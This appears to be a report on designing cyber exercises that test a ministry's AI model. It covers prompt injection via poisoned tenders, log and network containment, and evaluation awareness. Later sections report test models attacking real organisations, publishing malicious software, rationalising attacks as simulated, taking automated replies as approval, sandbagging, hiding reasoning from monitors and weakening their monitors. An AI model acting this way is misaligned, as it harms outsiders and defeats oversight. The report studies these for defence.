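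### Filters and logs

Filters are programs that screen the text going into a model and coming out of it. Without them, an attack's success rate applies to the model alone and not to the service. Testers sometimes want this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company tests the hacking skills of its Claude models without the filters and monitoring it provides for customers, because it wants to measure what the models can do. The ministry is asking about the whole service, so it should keep its filters on at their normal settings.

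The organisers need two versions of the logs, a full record for themselves and one for the blue team that contains only what the ministry's own staff would have. If the ministry's log omits the retrieved passages but the blue team's version includes them, the blue team may trace the leak to the tender in ten minutes, and the organisers will not learn how long the ministry would take.

A full record has to include everything the model read. Defence Cyber Marvel's 785 million tokens average about 280,000 per conversation, roughly the length of two novels. Automated functions that ran without a conversation account for some of those tokens, but players clearly typed only a tiny fraction of the text. An organiser who saved only the questions and answers would lose nearly all the material that shaped the answers, including any hidden instructions.

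The organisers also have to keep the logs where the assistant cannot change them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that agents have weakened their own monitors. He has a commercial interest in security, but the precaution is sensible.

### A provider that can change its mind

Someone on the white team should play the provider and work from the ministry's real contract. If the contract gives the provider two working days to answer a request for logs, the player should wait two working days, or announce the delay if the exercise is too short. If the player sent everything within five minutes, the exercise would not show how quickly a real investigation could proceed.

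The provider can also replace the model during the week without telling the players. To find out what changed, the organisers put the same 200 questions to both versions. Suppose the old version answers 180 correctly and the new one 182. The new version could still get 14 questions wrong that the old one got right, if it also corrects 16 of the old one's errors. Officials who have learned to trust the assistant on those 14 questions would then be relying on wrong answers. Some answers would differ even between two runs of the same version, so the organisers should ask each question several times before attributing a difference to the update.

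In a withdrawal scenario, the provider announces on Wednesday that it is closing the service, and the ministry has to continue without it or move to another company. This shows whether anyone kept a copy of the instructions and whether staff can still find the travel rules by hand. Testing the manual search requires a realistic document store, even though the model is gone.

### Which layers each risk needs

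In the table, "yes" means that the layer must match the ministry's own closely enough to behave in the same way.

| Layer | Attack on the service | Leakage in ordinary use | Reliance on wrong output | Agent action | Outage or change at the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | Only to measure how often it is wrong | Yes | Only for a change |
| Instructions | Yes | Yes | Only to measure how often it is wrong | Yes | Only for a change |
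| Document store | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where the action depends on a document | Yes |
| Tools and permissions | Yes | Permissions only | No | Yes | Only if staff rely on the tools |
| User identities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Filters | Yes | Yes | Only if they alter answers | Yes | Only for a change |
| Logs | To study detection | To study detection | To see whether staff checked | To study detection | To study the response |
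| Provider | To study the response | For text that staff send to it | No | To study the response | Yes |

Attacks on the service take the most effort to study. Reliance on wrong output takes the least, because the organisers can supply the wrong answer themselves and watch whether anybody checks it.

### Five ways to supply the model

The cheapest substitute for a model is a set of scripted replies. A program looks for words such as "hotel" and returns a prepared answer. Every team gets the same wrong threshold at the same moment, which makes it easy to compare how carefully they check it. But the program cannot follow a hidden instruction, and players will soon ask something the scriptwriter did not foresee.

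A human can also pose as the AI. Researchers who study how people use computers call this the Wizard of Oz method, and it is useful for testing a service that does not exist yet. The operator can answer unexpected questions, but does not have the same weaknesses as an AI. A person who finds a line in tiny print asking for the competing bids will recognise a trick, so the method is useless for studying prompt injection. It also needs a lot of staff. If each of the 2,797 conversations at Defence Cyber Marvel had taken an operator ten minutes, they would have required 466 hours, or about 12 people working a 40-hour week. Some operators would have been quicker or more helpful than others, so some teams would have had a better assistant.

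The organisers can run an open-weight model on the range. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. This works on an isolated range like Jamk's, where teams cannot connect to a commercial service. No provider can change the model between two editions of the exercise, and the teams' questions to the model stay on the range. The organisers have to buy or rent enough hardware for all the teams, and cap each team's use so that one team cannot slow down the others. They also have to trust the model file they download. Thäler (2025), in *Research reports Cyberspace and Cyber & Intelligence Analytics*, mentions backdoors in open source models among the risks that Swiss defence researchers study.

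If the ministry uses that open-weight model, this is clearly the best option. If it rents a closed model, the results may not apply to that model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That lag is shorter than the one at Defence Cyber Marvel, where the commercial model was about a year old. A bigger concern is that two equally capable models can respond differently to hidden instructions because their makers trained them differently.

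The organisers can measure the difference by trying the same 100 poisoned tenders on both models outside the exercise. Suppose 40 work on the open-weight model, 12 work on the ministry's model, and ten work on both. The exercise would then overstate the ministry's leak rate by a factor of more than three, but it would still find ten of the 12 attacks that work on the ministry's model. The open-weight model would therefore be useful for discovering attacks but would give a poor estimate of the leak rate.

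If the ministry rents a commercial model, the organisers get the most realistic results by using the same one through a controlled gateway, a computer that passes requests to the model and blocks everything else. Defence Cyber Marvel showed that this can work for dozens of teams, each with its own account. The disadvantages are fees, dependence on the provider's updates and a loss of secrecy, since the scenario, the simulated documents and the players' questions all go to an outside company. The loss of secrecy alone might rule out this approach for an exercise built around a real weakness in the power grid.

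The organisers can also record a real model's answers before the exercise and replay them during it. A recording of the ministry's assistant summarising the redundancy memo would show every team the exact wording of a real failure. Recordings cannot respond to new questions or attacks, so they suit studying how people react to an AI failure.

| Method | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Secrecy | Equal treatment of teams |
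|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted replies | Low | Exact | Low | Everything stays on the range | Exact |
| Human posing as the AI | Fluent, with human weaknesses | Poor | Many staff | Everything stays on the range | Depends on the operators |
| Open-weight model | High if the ministry uses it, otherwise uncertain | Good | Hardware and staff to run it | Everything stays on the range | Good with a cap on use |
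| Commercial model through a gateway | Highest if the ministry rents it | Depends on the provider | Fees and a gateway | The provider receives the text | Good with separate accounts and caps |
| Replayed recordings | Real answers, but no reaction to new input | Exact | Low after the recording | Everything stays on the range during play | Exact |

Organisers can combine these options. The ministry could use its own commercial model for the attacks, a recording to test whether staff check an answer, and a scripted error message for the outage. If the range is isolated, the ministry could play through the week with an open-weight model, then try the successful attacks on the commercial model in a separate test.

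### Luck and repeated attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

The tries are not always independent. Suppose the hidden line works 60% of the time when an official asks for a full summary and never when she asks only for the price, and that half the officials habitually ask each way. The average success rate is still 30%. But sending ten tenders to one official will produce a leak only about half the time, because half the officials ask only for the price. Sending one tender to each of ten officials brings the probability back to 97%. The organisers should therefore report both the number of attempts and how they were spread across officials.

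Scoring a team on a single attempt is also unfair because the result depends partly on luck. If two equally well-run teams each receive the tender once, each with a 30% chance of a leak, exactly one will leak in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). It is fairer to rerun each team's attack offline after the exercise and score the team on how often its version of the assistant leaks.

Before play begins, the organisers fix the version of the model and its settings. When the attack takes place, they save the full text sent to the model and a copy of the documents, permissions and mailboxes. Afterwards they can send the saved text to the model 100 times to see how much its response varies, or start from the official's question so that the search runs again too. The second method tests the whole service, but it needs working copies of the tools because the assistant may open a different folder, for which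 no reply was recorded.

With 30 leaks in 100 reruns, the 95% interval for the true leak rate is about 21% to 40%, compared with 7% to 65% for three leaks in ten reruns.

Some models have a setting that makes them always choose the most likely next word. This reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it, because small rounding differences in the provider's computers can change a word. The ministry's real assistant probably doesn't use this setting, so switching it on would make the simulation more repeatable but less realistic.

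SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every test of an AI system should leave a "receipt" of the version and configuration that ran. The column is about companies that buy such tests and learn months later that the tester set something up wrongly. The same could happen in an exercise, and if the ministry discovers in March that the filters were off on one server in November, a receipt would show which teams' results to discard.

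### Staff with a reason to use the assistant

The simulated service also needs users with work to do. If the players defend a network all week and have no office tasks, such as claiming for a hotel, they will have no reason to open the assistant, and a week without leaks will show little. If the organisers tell them to use it, they will use it more than they would in the office. It is better to give them tasks with ordinary deadlines, such as comparing five tenders by noon, and record whether they choose to use the assistant or the document store.

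The mix of tasks affects the overall leak rate, but the organisers can correct for this if they record each type of question separately:

| Type of question | Leaks per question | Share in the exercise | Share at the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.1% | 20% | 60% |
| Procurement | 0.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Personnel | 4% | 50% | 10% |

The exercise as a whole would have a leak rate of 2.17%. Weighting the results by the ministry's own mix, which it can take from its logs, would lower the rate to 0.61%. This correction assumes that simulated officials phrase their questions much as real ones do, so the organisers should base the wording on real questions with the names removed.

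### Keeping the exercise on the range

A simulated AI service can do real harm if it can reach systems outside the range. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The companies had told the models to break into computers, which the ministry's assistant would never have to do. But an exercise may well include AI agents on the red team, and an assistant that can send email can cause trouble without any hacking skill.

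Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, at three organisations. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the environment. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In another, the model published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

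Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an outside service after a configuration error by Irregular, and that Meta learned of it only when Irregular contacted it. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test by Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

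Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures to a single issue in one scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objects that cases can share a cause and still be separate incidents. Anthropic's account supports him, because its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The disagreement affects the remedy. Irregular plans to recheck before every run that its fictional names do not match real ones, which would help with the website but not with the harmful software. The model published that software under a name nobody had taken, so a check would have found no conflict. Organisers can avoid both problems by using names that no outsider can register, such as web addresses ending in .example or .test, or names they have registered themselves.

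Some testers allow internet access on purpose. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents the access that a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of them. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical to realism, since real attackers use it. But access can also spoil a measurement, as when the agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* looked up published solutions until the researchers took steps to prevent this. The ministry's assistant needs to reach only its model, so blocking everything else doesn't make the exercise less realistic.

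NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access they need, using machines that the testers discard after one use, and routing any network access through a monitored gateway with a list of permitted destinations. For the ministry, the list would contain only the model's address. The mail server would have no connection beyond the range, and the passwords on the range would work nowhere else. The organisers should also switch off any web search that the provider runs on its own computers, because a gateway on the range cannot block it.

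Written rules for the model are a weak safeguard. In Anthropic's tests, one model concluded that its target was real and stopped, while an older one also concluded this but carried on. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and an emergency shutdown that operators have practised.

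A rehearsal with the model is unlikely to reveal an open connection. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 100 rehearsal runs would have at most a 1% chance of including one. A technician can find an open connection in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from every machine on the range, and should repeat the check each morning and after any change to the network. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American agencies also suggest placing canaries (planted secrets and similar tripwires) to detect agents that exceed their limits.

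Even a correctly sealed range can fail. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* contrasts the configuration errors with a case at OpenAI, where an agent got out through a previously unknown flaw. Somebody therefore has to watch the traffic during the exercise, with the authority to stop it without first asking the people running it. That person should follow a simple rule and cut the connection whenever anything from the range reaches a real system, even if an attacker's hidden text caused it. The American agencies do not count an action with that cause as a loss of control, which is a sensible distinction for a report written afterwards but not for deciding when to stop.

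## Whether people and AI models behave in an exercise as they would outside it

Even an exact copy of the ministry's assistant gives misleading results if the officials or the model act differently because they are in an exercise. For this to happen, an official or the model must detect that it is a test and behave differently as a result.

A participant can recognise that a test is under way without recognising what is being tested. Players in a live-fire exercise always know that they are in one, but they may not know that the organisers are watching how they use the assistant. Likewise, an AI model may recognise that a network is fictional but not that somebody is checking whether it follows its instructions.

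### How an exercise changes what people do

People who expect an attack are better at spotting one. In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Parsons, McCormac and colleagues asked 117 people to deal with 50 emails and told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. Everyone in a cyber exercise likewise knows to expect attacks. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock varied the share of malicious emails between 1% and 20% and found that people were worse at detecting malicious emails when they were rare. An exercise is therefore likely to understate how often officials would approve an email to a stranger.

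Players may also distrust the assistant. A blue team that finds an unfamiliar AI service on its network has good reason to think the organisers put it there to cause trouble. Office staff whose employer has told them to use the assistant don't have this suspicion. The players' distrust lowers the measured reliance on wrong output, and also the number of leaks if they stop using the assistant altogether. Guarino and colleagues had a similar problem in their studies of attackers, because anything the researchers planted could stand out from the rest of the network. They used a language model to write files for the range, since participants might have recognised existing data sets.

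Other features of an exercise make people more careless. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do online banking tasks, some with their own accounts and others playing the role of a customer. The role-players behaved significantly less securely, presumably because their own accounts were not at risk. A player who pastes an invented classified paragraph into the chat window knows that no spy will read it, so the exercise may overstate how often people leak information this way.

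The tight timetable of a live-fire exercise probably has a similar effect. An analyst with ten minutes to finish an incident report may paste a whole log into the assistant, including passwords, when with more time she might have picked out only the relevant lines.

If the assistant is new to participants, the exercise could overstate or understate the risk. People check a new assistant's answers more closely, but they also try it out from curiosity, which creates more chances of a leak.

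Exercises tend to underestimate risk because of who takes part. They attract security specialists, many of them volunteers, who know what prompt injection is. If 10% of specialists and 40% of other officials would act on a wrong procurement threshold, an exercise with only specialists will give an estimate of about 10%, however many take part.

These effects can also distort a comparison between two designs, even with random assignment. Suppose requiring approval for email stops 80% of leaks when alert players do the approving, but only 30% when busy officials do. The exercise would overstate the value of approval. The problem is worst for protections that depend on somebody paying attention. It doesn't affect a rule that blocks all mail to outside addresses, because the rule works equally well however alert people are.

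### Ordinary staff and undisclosed objectives

The simplest remedy is to have ordinary officials use the assistant for office work while the blue team defends the network. The officials should have the assistant for several weeks before the attacks begin, so that using it is routine by then. The organisers can discard the data from the first fortnight, when curiosity affected how people used it.

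The organisers can also withhold the purpose of the exercise without hiding the exercise itself. They tell the officials that it will take place some time in the autumn, that it will record how they use office software, and that they will learn some details only afterwards. Each official can agree or decline. In a debriefing, the organisers explain that they were studying the assistant and let people withdraw their data. Managers should not see individual results, because an official who fears for her job cannot consent freely and will also be more careful than usual.

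In *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), researchers at Indiana University sent students fake emails without asking them first and told them afterwards. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% of the recipients entered their passwords, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger at the university. The students behaved naturally because they did not know about the study, but some were angry when they found out. For a ministry that needs the goodwill of its staff, getting consent in advance is probably worth a small loss of realism.

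Organisers can measure how much officials change their behaviour when they know the assistant is under test by telling only a random half of them. If 36 of 120 uninformed officials act on a wrong threshold, compared with 18 of 120 informed ones, then knowing about the test halves the measured risk. This gives organisers a rough idea of how much an exercise in which everybody knew would understate the risk.

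Before the debriefing, the organisers should ask the officials what they thought the exercise was about, because some of the half who were not told will have guessed. People may also disbelieve what the organisers tell them. In the Tularosa study, a written warning about deception had no clear effect on whether attackers believed they were being deceived.

### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The ministry's assistant would have to work this out from the text in front of it, such as odd company names or an unusually neat set of documents. Some precautions make the test more obvious, such as using web addresses ending in .example or .test, which mark the scenario as fictional. Even a closed test environment can contain clues. In an April 2026 post, AISI described an agent inside one that identified the institute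 by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred the identity of a human operator.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

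Another way is to measure how often a model mentions a test unprompted in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

The count misses any awareness that the model does not put into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI later revised the card to stress that it measures only metagaming that appears in the chain of thought. The card also reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A newer model that mentions tests less often may therefore be less aware of them, or may just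 write about them less.

A model can appear to have become safer only because it recognises tests more often. The researchers from Apollo and OpenAI found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested for alignment, that is, for whether they act as their developers intend. Suppose that the ministry's assistant leaks in 30% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the measured leak rate is 0.98 × 30% = 29.4%. If a new version suspects a test in 20.6% of runs, the measured rate falls to 23.8%, although the assistant is no safer in the office. Discarding the runs in which the assistant mentions a test would not reliably solve the problem, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways, for example by having easier tasks.

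Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. A model that concludes that the bids are invented may see no harm in mailing them out. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, in a simulated version of an earlier incident, its models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, the runs cannot show whether the models would have done the same to a real target.

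### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's tests of hacking ability show when evaluation awareness matters and when other differences from real life matter more. One test is a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, and was the second model to do so, after Claude Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 3% to 56%.

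Neither model completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI noted that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI also capped each attempt on its networks at 100 million tokens and expected better results with more tokens.

A model that completes all 32 steps has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do worse than it can. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, although this does not show that it would do so unprompted.

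The Last Ones also gives a model no reason to avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports AISI as saying that the exercise's networks have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model therefore does not have to choose between working fast and staying unnoticed, as an attacker in a monitored office would, so its success rate may overstate what it could do against a defended network.

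AISI's newer network, Zero Energy, fills some of these gaps. It has software that protects individual machines, and its designers did not deliberately add a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78%, but only under the same conditions.

Those conditions still favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no security team to respond to alarms, no real users and none of the clutter of an old network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre warned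 that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

### The July runs with internet access

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations outside the test, across ten of the runs.

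| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is better calculated per run than per action, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. But even the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The usual 95% interval for nine runs out of 43, about 10% to 36%, is therefore too narrow.

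The instructions may have contributed to the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

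During these runs Mythos 5 described its real targets as part of the test. If it believed this, the behaviour might be rare outside tests. In its August report, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

In July Anthropic said that in its own incidents, its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had shown individual pieces of output from one incident to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the task. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

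### Replaying the most serious case

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the explanation for AISI's own incident. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have had just before the most serious action in July and added facts suggesting that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the target.

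After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote in more than half of the samples that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, changing the evidence should have reduced them. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models used, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. This pattern fits an excuse better than an honest mistake. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between what the models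 said and what they did was clear in just three models.

The replays were themselves simulated, so some doubt remains. A model might describe a person as real because the summary does, and still act on subtler signs that nobody is there. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in one, partly because some models also write this in real use. This is sensible for deciding whether a problem exists, but we still would not know how often the behaviour would occur outside a test.

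Newer models behaved better in the replays. Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the July transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

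There is some evidence for each explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues never saw Claude Opus 5.5 attack, but its reasoning showed more awareness that somebody might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally do not attack. Anthropic had found in September that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Both explanations could be right, since the same training might make a model more honest about evidence and better at recognising tests. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the model's training and the clues that it is being tested one at a time.

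### Why the rates cannot simply be compared

AISI also reported a fully simulated test in September. Other AI models produced the results of every action the tested models took, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI said the main limitation of these results was that the models were aware of the simulation.

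The test also lacked a human supervisor. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted that the reply was probably automatic. In an office, a person might have said no, and the attack rate might have been lower.

| Test | What surrounded the model | What counted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
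| The Last Ones | Simulated company without defenders | Completing all 32 steps | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 |
| July runs | Simulated networks and the real internet | Any unsanctioned action against outsiders | Mythos 5: 9 of 43; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 |
| September runs | Everything simulated by AI models | A completed attack on outside software | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: none |
| October replays by AISI | Simulated continuation from just before an attack | Continuing the attack | Mythos 5: every sample with 16 additions |
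| Zero Energy | Hardened simulated company, internet off | Gaining control of the research systems | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI's July and September results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that a simulation doubles the rate of unsanctioned action, because the tasks and measures were different. In July, AISI counted any unsanctioned action, which the model took in 3% of runs. In September, it counted only completed attacks, which occurred in 6.3% of runs. The July figure also rests on a single run with unsanctioned action, and its 95% interval reaches about 15%.

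Anthropic's 83% for Mythos 5 may seem to contradict the nine runs out of 43, but it is a conditional probability:

P(attack in a run) = P(the run reaches the chosen point) × P(attack, once there)

If 5% of runs reached that point and 83% of those went on to attack, the rate for all runs would be about 4%.

A fair test of whether simulation changes behaviour would use the same model, task and definition of an attack, and vary only how real the surroundings were. Researchers cannot ethically let a model attack real people for this comparison. The best they can do is build a simulation and check that the model cannot distinguish it from reality.

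### Checking the ministry's assistant

The ministry has an easier task because most of its assistant's real work is harmless. The organisers can take 200 real questions from its log, with the names replaced, and mix them with 200 from the exercise. They then ask a separate copy of the model which ones come from a test, because asking the copy used in the exercise would hint that it is being tested. If the separate copy is right only about half the time, the questions contain few clues. If it is right 90% of the time, its explanations may show what to change, although they may not be accurate. The documents need the same check, since a neat document store can reveal a test even if the questions look real.

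Organisers can also base the exercise on real work. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation that included more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. A ministry could do the same with old requests for summaries, replacing the confidential details and adding a hidden line to some of the documents.

To measure the effect of the remaining awareness, the organisers can add an obvious clue, such as a folder called "Exercise 2026", to half of their offline reruns. If the assistant leaks in 30 of 100 reruns without the clue and 18 of 100 with it, the difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. That is too imprecise to be much use, but 400 reruns of each kind would halve the margin. A clear difference would show that recognising the exercise changes how often the assistant leaks. If there is no difference, either awareness does not matter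 or the assistant had already recognised the exercise without the clue. The organisers would need the guessing test to interpret that result.

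## Which findings hold for real deployments

After the exercise, the ministry must decide what to change in the office. It can observe the office but will rarely want to attack it, so it relies on results from elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this a problem of transportability, meaning whether researchers can apply an effect measured in an experiment to a different population that they can only observe. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in a review also called *External Validity*, distinguish this from generalisability, which concerns the population the participants came from. Exercises nearly always raise a question of transportability, because the players are not a random sample of the ministry's staff.

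### What has to match

Findley and colleagues list six dimensions on which a study and its target can differ: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) uses four: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For an AI service, it helps to split the treatment into the system and the attacker, since the ministry controls only the system.

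| Condition | Question for the ministry |
|---|---|
| People | Do the officials have the same skills, training and habits as the players? |
| System | Are the model, documents, permissions and filters the same? |
| Attacker | Would a real attacker have the red team's access, skill, patience and aims? |
| Setting | Are the workload, deadlines and supervision the same? |
| Outcome | Did the organisers count the event that the ministry worries about? |
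| Date | Has any of this changed since the exercise? |

The table leaves out mechanisms because they determine which differences matter. For example, if the officials are ten years older than the players, the age difference does not affect which folders the assistant can open, but it may affect how often people check its answers.

A red team that only sends poisoned tenders does not test an attacker who has taken over an official's logged-in session and could simply ask the ministry's assistant for the bids. This gap is easy to overlook. Traficom's *Cybersecurity in the first half of 2026* (2026) describes break-ins to Microsoft 365 accounts as among the most visible problems in Finland, with attackers increasingly hijacking logged-in sessions to get around two-step login.

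Two differences that are harmless separately can matter together. Findley and colleagues give the example of a survey experiment on foreign aid and social trust in Liberia in 2000. Its result might hold in a later year, or for another measure of trust, but not necessarily if both change. At the ministry, a new version of the model might refuse to email strangers but include more confidential text in its answers, so a finding about the old version's emails would be a poor guide to the new version's answers.

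Random assignment doesn't correct the errors that come from an unrepresentative sample or from measuring something other than what the researchers want to know about. Findley and colleagues count these as two of the four parts of the error in an estimated effect. The other two come from how researchers assigned the treatment and from differences between the groups. A randomised experiment removes those on average, but the first two can be just as large.

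Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list threats to external validity, which makes them look prudent, and seldom state the assumptions under which a result would carry over to another setting. "The players were security specialists" is one such threat. It is true of many exercises and doesn't help the ministry decide what to do. An assumption that would support a conclusion is that officials under pressure paste secrets into the assistant as often as players under pressure did. The ministry can check this assumption, which may turn out to be false.

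A selection diagram records such assumptions. The researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, then marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, no findings carry over. For pasted secrets, the simplest diagram has an arrow from workload to pasting and a marker on workload alone. If players also paste more freely because they know the secrets are invented, pasting needs a marker too, and the ministry can no longer use the exercise's pasting rates.

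### Correcting for a busier exercise

When only the workload differs between the exercise and the office, the ministry can correct for it. Suppose players paste a secret in 12% of pressured sessions and 2% of calm ones, and 80% of sessions are pressured in the exercise but only 5% at the office. Weighting the two rates by the office's mix of sessions gives an estimate of 2.5% for the office, compared with 10% in the exercise.

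Exercise: 0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × 2% = 10%

Office: 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%

This is the same arithmetic as the earlier correction for the mix of questions. Pearl and Bareinboim write the general version as a transport formula, where *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome, *z* the characteristic that differs, and an asterisk marks the new population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

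The sum runs over all values of *z*, which records whether a session is pressured. The term "do(x)" means that researchers imposed the treatment, here giving officials the assistant, instead of just observing it. The formula holds only if the rates within each condition are the same in both places.

The office's figure depends almost entirely on the calm rate. If the calm rate is 4% instead of 2%, the office's figure rises from 2.5% to 4.4%. If the pressured rate is 14% instead of 12%, it rises only to 2.6%. But an exercise with 80% pressured sessions gives an imprecise calm rate. Only 100 of 500 sessions are calm, so the 2% is based on two pasted secrets, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Even with the pressured rate fixed at 12%, the office's figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. Organisers who want to apply a rate to ordinary work should schedule more of it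 in the exercise, because an exercise with none gives no calm rate to put in the formula.

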